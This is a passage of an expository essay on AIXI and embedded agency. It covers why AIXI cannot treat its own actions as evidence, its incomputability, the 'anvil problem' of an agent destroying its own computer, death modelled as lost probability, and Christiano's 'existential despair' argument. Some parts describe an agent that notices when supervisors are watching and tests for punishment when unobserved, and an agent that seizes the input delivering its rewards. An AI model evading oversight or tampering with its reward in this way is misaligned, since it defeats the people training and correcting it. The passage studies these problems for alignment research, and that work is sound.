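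In AIXI's update, the corresponding factor is 1 after 20 choices and would still be 1 after 20 million. The interface alone causes this, not computational difficulty, since "the next action matches the last reading" is about as simple as a rule can be.

The order of events matters here. If a camera is pointed at the robot's arm instead, the agent sees which way the arm moves after each choice. The informative event is then a percept that follows an action, and AIXI's hypotheses do predict such percepts.

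| What the agent sees | Theories compared | Factor for a predictor of actions and percepts | Factor for AIXI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chip's state before each of 20 choices | The chip decides / the choices are coin flips | 2^20 | 1 |
| The arm's movement after each of 20 choices | The arm follows the choice / the arm moves at random | 2^20 | 2^20 |

So AIXI learns what its actions do as fast as any Bayesian could, and learns nothing from the chip about where they come from.

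AIXI can still learn about the chip. The scanner's readings are percepts, and an environment gains weight by predicting them. If the chip carries out some calculation, a program that carries out the same calculation will predict the next reading, so AIXI may end up with an excellent theory of the chip. But an environment gains no weight by predicting AIXI's action from the chip's state. When the scanner shows 0, AIXI still evaluates going right as an option and expects the world to respond accordingly.

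### When leaving out the actions is correct

The missing factor does no harm if the agent really is outside its environment. Suppose an agent is uncertain about both its own policy and its environment, and treats the two as independent. The starting weight of each pair is then the environment's weight times the policy's weight. After some history, the agent multiplies this by the probability that the environment gave to the percepts and by the probability that the policy gave to the actions. An environment's total weight is the sum of the weights of all the pairs that contain it. The policies contribute the same factor to this sum for every environment, so that factor cancels.

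Wyeth and Hutter construct a prior of this kind and show that the environment derived from it is AIXI's usual mixture, up to a constant factor. AIXI therefore updates as Bayes's rule prescribes for an agent that is certain that the process picking its actions is unrelated to the process producing its percepts. The prior expresses the same assumption that Alexei, the video-game player, makes, and in his case it is true.

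The assumption that policy and environment are independent is false for a robot whose policy runs on a chip that is part of the environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* treats the agent's policy and its environment together as one "universe". Agents in this framework weigh universes by how well they predict both actions and percepts, so an agent's own actions can be evidence about the rest of the world. This evidence is most useful when the world contains similar agents. For example, if several AI systems are copies of the same base model, what one does in a given situation is a good indication of what the others would do. An agent that starts out certain that its policy and its environment are independent cannot draw that inference from its own choices.

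Restoring the factor would affect how an agent decides as well as what it knows. An agent that treats its own action as evidence may choose an action because learning that it had taken it would be good news, which is the rule of evidential decision theory. Under causal decision theory, the agent considers only what the action would cause. Joint AIXI, a variant whose universal prior covers actions and percepts as one sequence, restores the factor and, as a result, does some evidential reasoning.

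### Harder to compute than its own hypotheses

The second obstacle concerns worlds that contain AIXI itself, for example a world where one AIXI agent can watch another. This obstacle does not depend on which events count as evidence.

Leike and Hutter locate AIXI in the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks problems by how far they lie beyond ordinary computation. Computable problems are at the bottom, at Δ⁰₁. Lower semicomputable functions, such as AIXI's environments, come next, at Σ⁰₁. Limit computable functions, which a program can compute by guessing and revising, are at Δ⁰₂. Above that, the program also needs an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer, such as whether a given program will halt.

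| Version of AIXI | Exact choice: upper bound | Choice within ε of the best: upper bound | Lower bound for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite lifetime | Δ⁰₃ | Δ⁰₂ | As hard as the halting problem (Σ⁰₁) |
| Infinite future, rewards count even if the interaction later stops | Δ⁰₃ | Δ⁰₂ | As hard as the halting problem (Σ⁰₁) |
| Infinite future, only futures that never stop count | Δ⁰₄ | Δ⁰₃ | One level harder (Π⁰₂) |

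The upper bounds in the table only limit how incomputable AIXI can be, while the lower bounds put it outside its own class of hypotheses. Suppose that one of AIXI's environments let the agent type in any history and then correctly displayed the action that AIXI would take after it. The correct display would have probability 1 and every other display would have probability 0. Since the environment is lower semicomputable, a program could produce rising estimates of these probabilities. The estimate for the correct display would eventually pass 1/2, while the others could never rise above 0. The program could wait until an estimate passed 1/2 and then output the corresponding action. AIXI would then be computable, but Leike and Hutter proved that it isn't, at least on the reference machine used in their proof. Wyeth and Hutter also infer computability from determinism and lower semicomputability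 in a proof about what joint AIXI can learn.

The argument also applies to an agent that only has to come within ε of the best value. Accepting a near-best action lowers AIXI by one level in the arithmetical hierarchy, from Δ⁰₃ to Δ⁰₂ in the better cases, but computing such an action is still as hard as the halting problem, so the agent remains incomputable.

An AIXI that observes another AIXI therefore loses the guarantee that its prediction errors will die out, but it still has a hypothesis that fits what the other has done so far, because any finite list of choices is the output of some program. Its hypotheses also include all the computable programs that carry out AIXI's calculation for a fixed number of steps and then act on the best guess. Adding AIXI to the list of hypotheses by hand doesn't solve the problem, because an agent with a longer list is a different agent, which the longer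 list may again leave out. Reflective oracles, devices that answer questions about programs that may use the same device, are an attempt to escape this regress.

### The same gap in a computable agent

A real robot would run some computable approximation of AIXI. AIXI's hypotheses could include that approximation, but the robot has only the approximation's hypotheses, which again leave out the program the robot is running.

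*The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) argues that the programs AIXItl runs don't have enough time to simulate AIXItl itself. AIXItl needs about t · 2^l steps per cycle, while each of its programs, of at most l bits, gets only t. If t is one million and l is 20, a cycle takes about a trillion steps, so a program that tried to work out what an identical AIXItl would do next would reach its time limit with about a millionth of the work done. A larger t wouldn't help, because a cycle would still take about 2^l times as many steps as each program gets. Bensinger calls the programs "hypotheses", and although they are actually competing policies, a policy that contains a model of the world has to run that model within the same t steps.

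The main limit is time. The AIXItl algorithm is quite short, so a program of moderate length could contain all of it but would never finish running it.

This half of the criticism is weaker on its own. Any agent that compares many candidate programs, each with a fixed limit on computation, will use more computation than any one candidate is allowed. People can't simulate their own brains neuron by neuron either, yet they know they have brains. A rough model of oneself is often good enough. The interface problem is more serious because it would remain even with unlimited computing power, and because it affects rough models as much as exact ones, including one as rough as the rule in the chip example.

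### What AIXI can learn by watching itself

Bensinger's piece is a dialogue between a critic, who presents arguments by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and some of Bensinger's own, and Xia, an invented defender of AIXI. Xia argues that AIXI has plenty of self-models, which it keeps in its model of the environment. To supply the data, Xia proposes a scanner that sweeps over AIXItl's transistors and records each one's state as a 0 or a 1 in AIXItl's input. With this and some ordinary sensors, AIXItl could learn in detail how its hardware works and relates to its surroundings.

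The critic in Bensinger's dialogue accepts that AIXI could correctly predict the scanner's output, but denies that this would help. He argues that whatever the scanner shows, AIXI will keep calculating as if the AIXI formula determines its future actions from its memories, and as if damage to the transistors could not change that.

Hutter seems to think the problem matters little in practice. Wyeth summarized Hutter's view in a comment on Bensinger's piece, warning that the summary was rough. According to Wyeth, Hutter expects an agent to form a model of itself by watching its actions through its camera, much as people can see their own hand as they write. AIXI may not compress its own action bits, but it does compress what it observes of their results, so it will form a model of its hardware, except perhaps for the part that produces and stores those bits.

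The two rows of the first table show why this is right, and why Hutter makes an exception for the chip. When a hand moves after a command, AIXI receives a percept that follows an action, so it can learn how far the hand reaches and how much it can lift. It can also learn that commands stop working when the battery is flat, or that a cable runs from a computer in the robot's chest to its arm and that the arm goes limp without it. Hutter and the critics therefore largely agree about what AIXI has trouble modelling, but disagree about how much it matters.

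Another commenter, dankane, tried to extend what AIXI could learn. Suppose AIXI comes across a large computer, BRAIN, whose outputs always agree with its own. It may suspect that the world responds to BRAIN's outputs and not to AIXI's. Both theories predict the same percepts as long as the outputs agree, so AIXI would have to make the outputs differ to test them. It could tamper with BRAIN slightly, at a moment when little is at stake, and see which output the arm follows. The result would be a percept, and AIXI would update on it in the normal way.

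This is a good experiment, but it works only if the tampering takes effect after AIXI chooses an action. If the tampering changed the choice itself, AIXI's history would record the changed choice as the action it took, the arm would follow it, and AIXI would see nothing unusual. Changing the wiring between the chip and the arm can therefore surprise AIXI, but changing the chip may not.

Bensinger answered that even after a successful test, AIXI would regard BRAIN as a tool, like a shovel or a remote-controlled robot. In dankane's view, an agent that believed it could affect the world only through BRAIN would have enough reason to be careful with it. The anvil problem is the worry that an AIXI-like agent would not be careful enough and would destroy its own computer.

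### Can AIXI represent "this object is me"?

In the strongest version of the criticism, AIXI's hypothesis space does not include the possibility that a changeable material object produces AIXI's behaviour. A commenter called Cyan objected that if a computer program can carry out a sound way of reasoning about oneself as a physical thing, then that program is already one of AIXI's hypotheses.

Bensinger conceded much of this. AIXI can simulate human scientists, so its hypotheses include reasoners who understand that they are made of matter. But he maintained that none of these hypotheses represents AIXI, the agent considering them, as "me". As he put it, AIXI can entertain every physical hypothesis but not every indexical one, meaning a hypothesis about which thing in the world one is.

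But AIXI's hypotheses contain something like the arrow. A program that simulates a physical world must also specify which states of that world to print as percepts and where to feed in the actions. The commenter itaibn0 noted in the same discussion that every program to which AIXI gives weight must single out the chunk of the universe that correlates with AIXI's inputs and actions. AIXI can therefore represent where it sees from and where it acts. But these programs take its actions as input from outside the simulated world, and so leave out that events at that place determine how it acts.

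Another commenter, V_V, described a program that comes close to filling the gap. It simulates a world and accepts AIXI's actions up to a certain cycle. After that it ignores them, and a subroutine called AGENT acts in AIXI's place. The program is a legitimate environment because it gives the probability of each percept for any sequence of actions. AIXI can use it to predict that later rewards will be lower if its last effective action damages AGENT. AGENT can't be AIXI itself, which is not computable, but it can be any computable approximation.

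The last effective action is essential to V_V's design. A program that ignored AIXI's actions from the start would predict the same rewards whatever AIXI did. It would add the same amount to the value of every option, so it would not affect the choice, however much weight it had.

V_V's program shows that Cyan was right about what AIXI can express, at least for approximations of AIXI, but not that the program would ever have much weight. When AIXI makes a decision in cycle t, the programs of this kind that matter are those that hand over to AGENT immediately afterwards. Until then, each responds to AIXI's actions and predicts percepts exactly as an otherwise identical program that never hands over would. AIXI's observations therefore can't change the ratio between the two programs' weights, which stays at its prior value. If the handover and the code for AGENT add 30 bits, V_V's program starts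 with about a billionth of the other's weight, and the ratio is the same after a million cycles. A predictor that also scored programs on how well they predicted actions could close that gap in 30 binary choices, if AGENT predicted each one correctly and the other program gave both options equal probability.

Programs whose handover is in the past don't gain weight relative to the ordinary program either. If AGENT would have chosen differently from AIXI, and the world responded to AIXI's choice, such a program made a wrong prediction and loses weight. If AGENT would have chosen the same action, both programs made the same prediction, so their relative weights don't change.

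The outcome then depends on which programs are shorter, and the commenters disagreed about that. Cyan expected the realistic programs to be shorter, because a program that exempts one computer from the usual laws of nature needs extra code for the exemption. itaibn0 replied that the extra code is there in any case, since AIXI has to receive its percepts and send its actions somewhere. Neither calculated any lengths, and the result could differ between reference machines. V_V also asked how AIXI would learn to give the realistic programs a high weight, and suggested that the innate priors and tutoring that seem to work for people could in principle work for AIXI too. That is a fair defence of a well-prepared AIXI, but it relies on someone else to choose the prior or do the teaching.

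## Does AIXI expect to die, and would it destroy its own computer?

In the usual version of the anvil problem, someone runs AIXI on an imaginary computer with unlimited computing power, connects it to a robot and rewards it for scientific discoveries. AIXI does so well that its owners let it design its own experiments. It then uses the robot to drop an anvil on its own computer to see what will happen.

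Bensinger's dialogue makes the most detailed case that an AIXI-like agent could make this mistake. The critic in the dialogue argues that AIXI will always expect its percepts to continue, and that rewards and punishments can't reliably make up for that belief.

### Why AIXI might expect to go on forever

The critic argues mainly from simplicity. AIXI has received a percept in every cycle so far, and many programs fit that record. Some of them predict that the percepts will end when the anvil lands. According to the critic, for any such program there is a shorter one that outputs the same history and then keeps producing percepts. Predicting an end takes extra bits because it requires a special rule with no precedent in the history, and nothing AIXI has seen counts against the shorter program.

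He compares AIXI's position to that of someone whose toaster has burned and cut them in implausible ways one morning. That person may well expect another burn, but they would hardly conclude that the universe will cease to exist if they try to make toast again.

Xia, the defender of AIXI, points out that some sequences do decline to zero. After 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, a good predictor should give serious weight to a program that prints 2 and then 0 forever. The critic accepts this but thinks that a real ending is much stranger, more like finding the word "pineapple" in a list of numbers. He adds that an agent approaching a cliff will have seen a mix of good and bad rewards rather than a countdown, and every run of zeros or punishments so far will have ended.

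AIXI's expectations would instead depend on its past. If it has spent its life in a laboratory, it may expect to go on seeing the laboratory. If grit on its camera lens has often blurred its view, it may think that smashing the camera will help it see more clearly.

People haven't experienced their own deaths either, but they have seen others die. The critic sees himself as one mind among many, so he can infer from other people's deaths that he can die too. AIXI can watch the same events and predict them just as well, but he argues that it has no reason to think it is like the agents it watches. A commenter on the dialogue gave the example of an AIXI that watches its identical twin being crushed. The watcher's own percepts continue, so the twin's destruction is just another percept to it.

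To get around this, another commenter suggested an experiment that puts several AIXI-like agents in a room, lets each one read the others' streams of observations and rewards, and drops an anvil on one of them. The survivors will then read garbage from the crushed agent's stream. A program that generates every stream by the same rule predicts garbage for any crushed machine, including the survivor's own. Exempting the survivor's machine makes the program longer, and if the exemption takes 5 bits, the longer program has 1/32 of the shorter one's weight.

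This reply is good because it makes the deaths of others part of a pattern that includes AIXI's own percepts, but it isn't conclusive. The reader's own percepts don't arrive through a cable from another machine, and a program with separate rules for direct and relayed percepts may not need an exemption.

Xia also suggests that a finite lifetime could stand in for death, because AIXI ignores any reward after its last cycle, m. The critic replies that the programmers set m in advance, whereas an accident can happen at any time.

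### Training by small punishments

Xia next proposes leaving AIXI's beliefs alone and training its behaviour. A supervisor lowers the reward a little whenever the robot starts to lift the anvil or approaches a volcano, and raises it when the robot moves away. AIXI doesn't have to understand death if it has learned to expect low rewards as it gets closer to something deadly. Xia expects it to generalise well enough to recognise a ninth deadly thing after training on eight.

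Bensinger's critic gives three reasons why this would fail. One is that AIXI learns what its supervisors consider deadly, which may differ from what is deadly. If AIXI predicts that they won't recognise an exotic danger, it expects no punishment and has no reason to avoid it.

Another objection is that small, passing punishments don't teach an agent to fear a permanent loss. Suppose that AIXI loses 1 unit of reward for approaching a cliff and gives a 2% probability to a reward of 100 at the bottom. If it expects life to continue as before even if it finds nothing there, it jumps, because the expected gain of 2 exceeds the loss of 1. To rule this out, the supervisors would have to make AIXI expect a punishment about as large as all the reward it could still earn. The critic warns that fear of this punishment might then dominate AIXI's behavior.

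The third reason is that AIXI may notice a hand moving towards the button before each punishment. It will suspect that there are no punishments when the hand is absent, test this when nobody is watching, and find that it is right.

Some jobs also make the training harder. A robot that rescues climbers has to work at cliff edges, so it can't simply learn to avoid them. And if a robot tampers with its own memory, it may forget the punishment for tampering.

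Xia proposes starting AIXI in a simulated hell, so that it will fear going back there if its body is destroyed. The critic replies that a fear strong enough to stop AIXI from ever testing it would probably distort its other decisions too, and that AIXI would test a weaker fear and find it unfounded.

These difficulties are real, but they aren't all about self-knowledge. An agent that knew it ran on transistors could also learn to watch the supervisor's hand, but it would have another reason to stay away from the cliff. The argument about training therefore shows that punishment is a poor substitute for knowing about the danger, but it doesn't settle whether AIXI can know about it.

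### AIXI's hypotheses already include endings

The critic says that AIXI implicitly treats death as impossible, "no matter what". Xia proposes to fix this by adding programs that halt. But AIXI as Hutter defined it doesn't need this addition, because its mixture already contains programs that stop producing percepts, such as 111 in the two-cycle example.

An ending doesn't always take extra bits either. For example, a program could print every positive whole number equal to the sum of its own digits, each raised to the power of the number of digits, such as 153 = 1³ + 5³ + 3³. There are only 88 of these numbers, and the largest has 39 digits, so the program prints all 88 and then searches forever without printing another. It contains no instruction to stop, and a program that printed the same 88 numbers and then kept printing would almost certainly be longer.

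Something similar could happen with a program that simulates a robot's world and prints whatever arrives through the camera cable. Once the simulated anvil has crushed the cable, the program might stop, print blanks or read from some other part of the simulated world, depending on how it was written. The critic may still be right about many robots that have never been damaged, but his argument rests on a plausible, unproven guess about program lengths.

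Suppose he is right, and AIXI assigns only a small probability p to the blow ending its percepts. This alone doesn't give it a reason to drop the anvil, because AIXI runs an experiment only if it expects doing so to increase its reward.

Suppose AIXI expects an average reward of 0.6 per cycle if it leaves the anvil alone. If it drops the anvil, there is a probability p that the blow ends its percepts, which is worth 0, and a probability q that the blow gives it a perfect life with a reward of 1 per cycle. Otherwise, nothing changes. Dropping the anvil therefore gains 0.4 · q and loses 0.6 · p, so it raises the expected reward only if q is more than 1.5 times p. But an unprecedented perfect life would also require a special rule, so the argument that makes p small makes q small as well.

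The critic replies that AIXI might come to see its body as an encumbrance and believe that, without its clumsy robot arm, it could lift heavier things by telepathy. He compares this to people who know that partial brain damage impairs the mind but believe that complete brain damage sets it free. A commenter answered that people hold such beliefs with far more confidence than the evidence warrants, and that a Solomonoff predictor should weigh the evidence better. The commenter seems to be right, because an agent that has often lost reward when its motors or camera were damaged has more reason to expect further losses than to expect telepathy.

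Another commenter described an agent that would have plenty of such evidence. It runs on machines in several cities, and the machines share their data. Each time one is destroyed, the agent can no longer see or act in that city. After a few losses, it could predict how losing the last machine would affect its influence on the world, and therefore its rewards.

An AIXI that underestimates p is therefore more likely to be careless than suicidal. It has no particular reason to crush its computer, but it may take a shortcut under a hanging anvil to save a few seconds, because it estimates the risk as close to zero.

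### Death as lost probability

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, turned the programs that stop into a theory of death. In their definition, an agent dies in cycle t if the environment returns no percept after the agent's action. A policy needs a percept before it can choose the next action, so the interaction is over. The probability of death in an environment ν is the probability that ν fails to assign to any percept:

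L_ν = 1 − sum of ν(e | history, action) over all possible percepts e.

AIXI's own estimate of its risk is the same quantity calculated with its mixture, ξ.

A more familiar way to model death is as an absorbing state, in which the agent receives the same percept forever, whatever it does. Martin and colleagues' Theorem 5 shows that any environment that loses probability can be converted into one with such a state without changing the value of any policy. The conversion adds a "death percept" with a reward of 0, which receives exactly the missing probability and repeats forever once it has appeared. The values stay the same because the only new terms in the sum are rewards of 0 multiplied by their probabilities.

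AIXI therefore behaves as if death meant a reward of 0 forever, even though its definition doesn't mention death. The theorem also weakens the critic's "pineapple" argument, because AIXI doesn't have to predict a true ending to avoid the anvil. Predicting a blank image and a reward of 0 in every later cycle would have the same effect on its choice, and these are ordinary percepts. The critic can still object that zeros have never lasted forever in AIXI's experience, so predicting a permanent blank would be a bold extrapolation, but it would still be a prediction about familiar kinds of percepts.

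Wyeth and Hutter give an example of how lost probability can deter an agent. Action 1 always pays 1. Action 2 pays 2, but each time the agent takes it, the interaction has a 1/2 probability of ending before the reward arrives. A reward in cycle t is weighted by 2^(−t), so always taking action 1 is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. Always taking action 2 would be worth 2 if it were safe, but the agent receives the reward in cycle t with probability 2^(−t), so the value is only 2 · (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3. An agent that knows this environment therefore prefers always taking action 1 to always taking action 2, even though nobody specified a penalty for dying.

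However, Wyeth and Hutter doubt that AIXI's lost probability should be read as a risk of death. A program that stops may describe a world in which the percepts end, or it may be a predictor that has failed. On the second reading, the lost probability represents total ignorance about what comes next. AIXI includes programs that stop because no algorithm can filter them out, not because there is reason to think the agent might die. Wyeth and Hutter say they know of no strong argument that the lost probability tends to coincide with a chance of death.

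This is a serious objection. In the two-cycle example, the missing 1/8 came from a quirk of the toy reference machine, not from any danger. An AIXI that avoided actions with a lot of lost probability might be avoiding situations where many of its programs happen to get stuck.

If rewards are never negative, the two readings can still lead to the same choices. An agent that doesn't know what comes next, and is cautious enough to assume the worst, will assume it gets no further reward, just as if it expected to die. Wyeth and Hutter show that AIXI's standard value function can be recovered with methods for imprecise probabilities, which are designed for this sort of ignorance. With negative rewards, the readings differ. Death is worth 0, which is better than anything the agent can get by living, while the worst continuation is an endless run of the lowest reward.

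### Adding or subtracting a constant

Martin and colleagues show how the implicit reward of 0 affects an agent that knows its true environment. If rewards are never negative and at least one available action has a nonzero value, the agent will not take an action that leads to certain immediate death (Theorem 7). If rewards are always negative and some action leads to certain immediate death, the agent will take that action or another that does the same (Theorem 8).

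Suppose the agent can stay alive for certain, and living is worth 0.3, measured as a weighted average of future rewards. Death is worth 0, so the agent chooses to live. If we subtract 1 from every reward, living is worth -0.7 but death is still worth 0, so the agent chooses to die.

| | Value of living | Value of death | The agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 0.3 | 0 | Live |
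| 1 subtracted from every reward | −0.7 | 0 | Die |
| 1 subtracted, with death modelled as a state that has its own reward | −0.7 | −1 | Live |

Subtracting the same amount from every reward normally doesn't change which option is best, because the value of every option falls by the same amount. Here the value of death stays the same, because after death there is no percept and so no reward to subtract 1 from. The problem goes away if the designer represents death as an explicit state, as in the last row, because its reward then falls from 0 to −1 along with the others.

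These theorems concern an agent that knows exactly which actions are fatal, whereas AIXI has to estimate this. But AIXI's value function treats lost probability in the same way, so rewards between −1 and 0 would give AIXI a reason to look for actions with a lot of lost probability. If Wyeth and Hutter are right, those actions need not be dangerous. The agent might work to reach a situation in which its programs fail, and then still be alive and receiving negative rewards.

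Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using the effect as a safety device. Designers could give an agent negative rewards so that it would destroy itself once it became competent enough, instead of improving itself towards superintelligence. They admit that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous, and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself would be hard. The device would also depend on the agent having accurate beliefs about what would kill it, and their other theorems give reasons to doubt that its beliefs would be accurate.

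### Survival as evidence of safety

If the true environment is computable and carries no risk of death, AIXI's estimate of that risk correctly goes to 0. Martin and colleagues then consider a risky environment.

Every risky environment has a safe twin, made by rescaling the percept probabilities so that they sum to 1. The twin keeps their relative probabilities, but it always produces a next percept. Each time AIXI survives a cycle in which the risky environment gave it some chance of dying, the twin gains weight relative to the risky environment, because it assigned a higher probability to the percept AIXI received. According to Theorem 10, the twin's relative weight never falls. Only AIXI's death could favour the risky environment, and AIXI can't update on that.

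Theorem 11 extends this to AIXI's overall estimate. If the true environment is computable, AIXI's estimated probability of dying in the next cycle goes to 0 along the path it actually takes, however dangerous that path is.

To see how fast this can happen, suppose an agent starts by giving probability 1/2 to there being no risk of death and 1/2 to there being a 10% risk at every step. The probability of surviving n steps is 1 under the first hypothesis and 0.9^n under the second.

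| Steps survived | Belief in "no risk" | Estimated risk at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 5% |
| 10 | 0.74 | 2.6% |
| 20 | 0.89 | 1.1% |
| 50 | 0.995 | 0.05% |

If the risk of death is really 10%, the agent grows more confident that it will survive while the risk stays the same. Martin and colleagues call this an observation selection effect, because AIXI only sees histories in which it has survived.

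This is still ordinary conditioning. If 1,000 agents start in worlds without risk and 1,000 in worlds with a 10% risk of death at each step, all of the first group and about 122 of the second will still be running after 20 steps. Of these 1,122 survivors, 89% are in safe worlds, and each survivor assigns that same probability to being in one. A bystander who started with the same beliefs and saw that an agent was still running would reach the same conclusion.

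The survivors in the risky worlds are wrong because they were unlucky enough to get misleading evidence, which can happen to anyone. Unusually, they can never get the evidence that would correct them. If there is a fault, it lies in the starting beliefs, since a designer who knows that the world is dangerous should not give an agent even odds that it is safe. Theorem 11 also does not describe what happens to most agents in such a world. At a 10% risk of death per step, only about 1 in 38,000 would survive 100 steps.

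The starting weights may make AIXI more cautious in any case, because the safe twin needs extra code for the rescaling. If that code takes 10 bits, the risky environment starts with 1,024 times the twin's weight. With a 10% risk of death per step, the twin would catch up after AIXI had survived 66 steps.

Theorem 10 also makes the critic's complaint about other agents' deaths more precise. Suppose AIXI sees many machines fall through thin ice. It will learn that the ice is thin and that machines stop working when they fall in. Under one hypothesis, AIXI's own percepts would also end if it fell in, and under the safe twin they would continue. Both hypotheses make the same predictions about the ice and the other machines, so nothing AIXI sees happen to those machines can favour the first over the second.

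A person's observations likewise can't refute the theory that they alone are immortal. People reject it because it makes an arbitrary exception. AIXI can reject such a theory for the same reason only if the exception makes the program longer, which is why the experiment with the shared streams matters.

AIXI can also keep expecting an action to kill it if it never takes that action. In Martin and colleagues' example, AIXI can either take an action that is always safe or jump off a cliff and die, and it always takes the safe action. That action carries no chance of death even in the environment where the cliff is deadly, so AIXI's survival is no evidence against that environment. AIXI becomes certain that it will live forever on its present path, but it may still believe that jumping would kill it.

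The example assumes that AIXI considers the cliff likely enough to be deadly that it stays away. Otherwise, it may jump and die without learning anything from the fall. An AIXI that starts out expecting anvils to be dangerous can therefore keep that belief indefinitely, while one that doesn't has to learn it from experiences it survives.

### Souls, pain and first mistakes

Hutter has reportedly always insisted that AIXI would not drop an anvil on its head. He argues that dualism isn't a problem for humans in the real world, since people long believed in souls and mostly got along fine. This is a fair answer to the claim that a false theory of the mind must lead to self-destruction.

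But people have more than a theory of the mind to protect them. Commenters on Bensinger's dialogue noted that most religions with a heaven also explicitly prohibit suicide, and that believers wear helmets and go to hospital. One commenter took this as a sign that believers act as if death were bad, whatever they say. People also feel pain. Those who can't may walk on an injured foot until it has to be amputated, even if they understand nerves and brains. The historical evidence therefore shows that an agent with a false theory can survive if something else makes it careful.

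A designer could give AIXI something like pain by connecting damage sensors to its reward. AIXI would learn to avoid whatever set them off, long before it understood what the signals meant. The sensors would work even when no supervisor was watching to press a button, which answers the critic's point about the hand. They don't answer his point about permanent loss, because signals about minor damage can't teach AIXI what it is like to be destroyed.

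A more general reply is that a first mistake can ruin any learner if it can't be undone, whatever the learner believes about itself. A commenter on the dialogue said that this kind of mistake would have maimed or killed his children long ago if their parents hadn't watched over them.

Mathematical results strongly support this reply. BayesExp, the agent with added exploration, approaches the best available value on average over time. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent approaches that value without the averaging, in every computable environment. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) observes that agents meeting either standard have to explore even traps, since the traps might contain hidden rewards.

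Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a theorem about environments that contain no "heaven", meaning no course of action whose value approaches the maximum. For any event definable in terms of the agent's history, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent in such an environment will with probability 1 either cause the event or lose the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation because an advanced agent in the real world that could no longer find any way to destroy itself would have lost much of its normal power to act.

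The proof doesn't depend on whether the agent has a model of itself. The same result would apply to a robot that perfectly understood its own chip, if it had to succeed in every computable environment. AIXI has no such guarantee of success, and this protects it here, because it stops exploring when it no longer expects exploration to increase its reward.

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee defers to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more, and its probability of deferring goes to 0 over time. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor. Mentee doesn't need a correct theory of its own mind to learn this way.

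Bensinger responds by distinguishing mistakes caused by too little data from mistakes caused by a bad prior. A newborn may drop an anvil on itself because it has never seen anything dangerous happen, but he thinks AIXI might do so even after seeing many dangerous things. He accepts that his criticism is "very wrong" if AIXI starts without a conception of death and eventually arrives at one.

AIXI passes part of that test. From the start, its hypotheses include some in which its experience ends and others in which it receives only blank observations and no reward forever. It can also learn to avoid anything that resembles what has damaged its body before. So it is wrong to claim that AIXI can't represent death or that it would seek out the anvil. Like any learner, it could still be destroyed by a danger it has never met.

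A narrower problem remains with the computer itself. People learn from alcohol, anaesthetics and blows to the head that interfering with the brain changes what they think and do, and they can extrapolate to what would happen if the brain were destroyed. AIXI can make the corresponding inference about its arm. In one of Xia's proposed lessons, a magnet held near a fuse slows the robot's right arm, and AIXI would see this happen. But if the magnet changed AIXI's choice of action, AIXI would notice nothing unusual, just as with the tampering in dankane's experiment.

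Unlike a person, AIXI therefore doesn't take small, survivable interference with its chip as a warning about large, fatal interference. An anvil that fell on the whole robot would resemble damage that AIXI has learned to fear, but one that crushed only the chip and left the camera and arm intact might not. Hardened AIXI is meant to detect interference with the chip by recomputing its past choices and comparing them with the actions taken.

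## What else goes wrong when such an agent runs on a physical computer?

An AIXI-like agent that never damages its computer could still fail because it runs on one. It might conclude that its actions have no effect, overlook the side effects of its own calculations, or take control of the input that delivers its rewards. It would have an incentive to take control of that input even if it understood its hardware perfectly.

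### Doubting that actions matter

Christiano (2011), in *AIXI and Existential Despair*, argues that an AIXI-like agent is likely to become a good physicist and then behave erratically as a result. He imagines the agent's computer inside an indestructible box, which rules out accidents with anvils. One wire brings in the agent's percepts, and another carries its outputs to the rest of the world. The laws and initial state of the universe have a short description, which the agent can work out. Many hypotheses then fit everything it has seen, including these three:

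| Hypothesis | What sets the output wire | What the agent's choice changes | Length compared with Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | The agent's choice | Whatever the wire controls | About 10,000 bits longer |
| Model 2 | Physics alone | Nothing | – |
| Model 3 | Physics alone | Nothing, except that the output 0011011000111010100 brings a large reward | Slightly longer |

Model 2 describes a universe that contains the agent's computer as an ordinary physical object, and this computer sends the correct signals down an intact output wire. Models 1 and 2 therefore predict the same percepts for the actions the agent actually takes. They differ only in what they predict would happen if the agent chose something else, and AIXI's formula requires those predictions to compare actions.

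Christiano assumes it takes about 10,000 bits to specify that the agent's outputs set the voltage on one particular wire at particular times. Model 2 omits this specification, so it gets 2^10,000 times Model 1's weight, a factor with more than 3,000 digits.

Despite its weight, Model 2 has no influence on what the agent does. Like any program that ignores the agent's actions from the start, it adds the same amount to the value of every option, so it can't change which one the agent prefers. If Models 1 and 2 were the only hypotheses, the agent would act exactly as if Model 1 were certain. Christiano adds that it would then be as careless about its hardware as the agent in the anvil problem. Its choices make a difference only under Model 1, where they control the wire whatever happens to the computer.

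With Model 3 in the mixture, the agent behaves even worse. Suppose the trigger and its reward add 100 bits to Model 2. Model 3 then outweighs Model 1 by a factor of 2^9,900, and no bounded reward under Model 1 can make up for that. The agent outputs the string, nothing special happens, and it moves on to a Model 4 with a different string. There are more than 500,000 strings of 19 bits alone. Christiano calls Model 3 an intentionally silly example. He expects many equally strange hypotheses to determine the agent's behaviour, with arbitrary results, rather than the agent testing strings one after another.

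### Do the strange hypotheses cancel out?

Wyeth made two replies in a comment on Christiano's piece. One is that an agent in full control of its actions can ignore the possibility that the environment computes them, because this possibility cancels out of the expected utilities. That is true of Model 2, but Christiano had already made the same point. The argument doesn't remove Model 3, in which one output still matters.

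Another commenter did address Model 3, arguing that for every hypothesis in which a string adds some reward, there is another in which the same string subtracts as much. If the two are equally complex, their effects should cancel, and Model 1 would then determine the agent's choices.

Christiano considers it "outlandishly unlikely" that everything cancels out and the agent behaves normally. On a given reference machine, "add" and "subtract" may not have equally short programs, and a difference of a single bit gives one hypothesis twice the weight of the other. For Model 1 to determine the agent's behavior, their weights would have to balance to nearly 3,000 decimal places. Bounded rewards also upset the balance. An agent that already receives 0.6 out of a possible 1 can gain at most 0.4 from a strange string but can lose 0.6.

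### Are the actions a free input?

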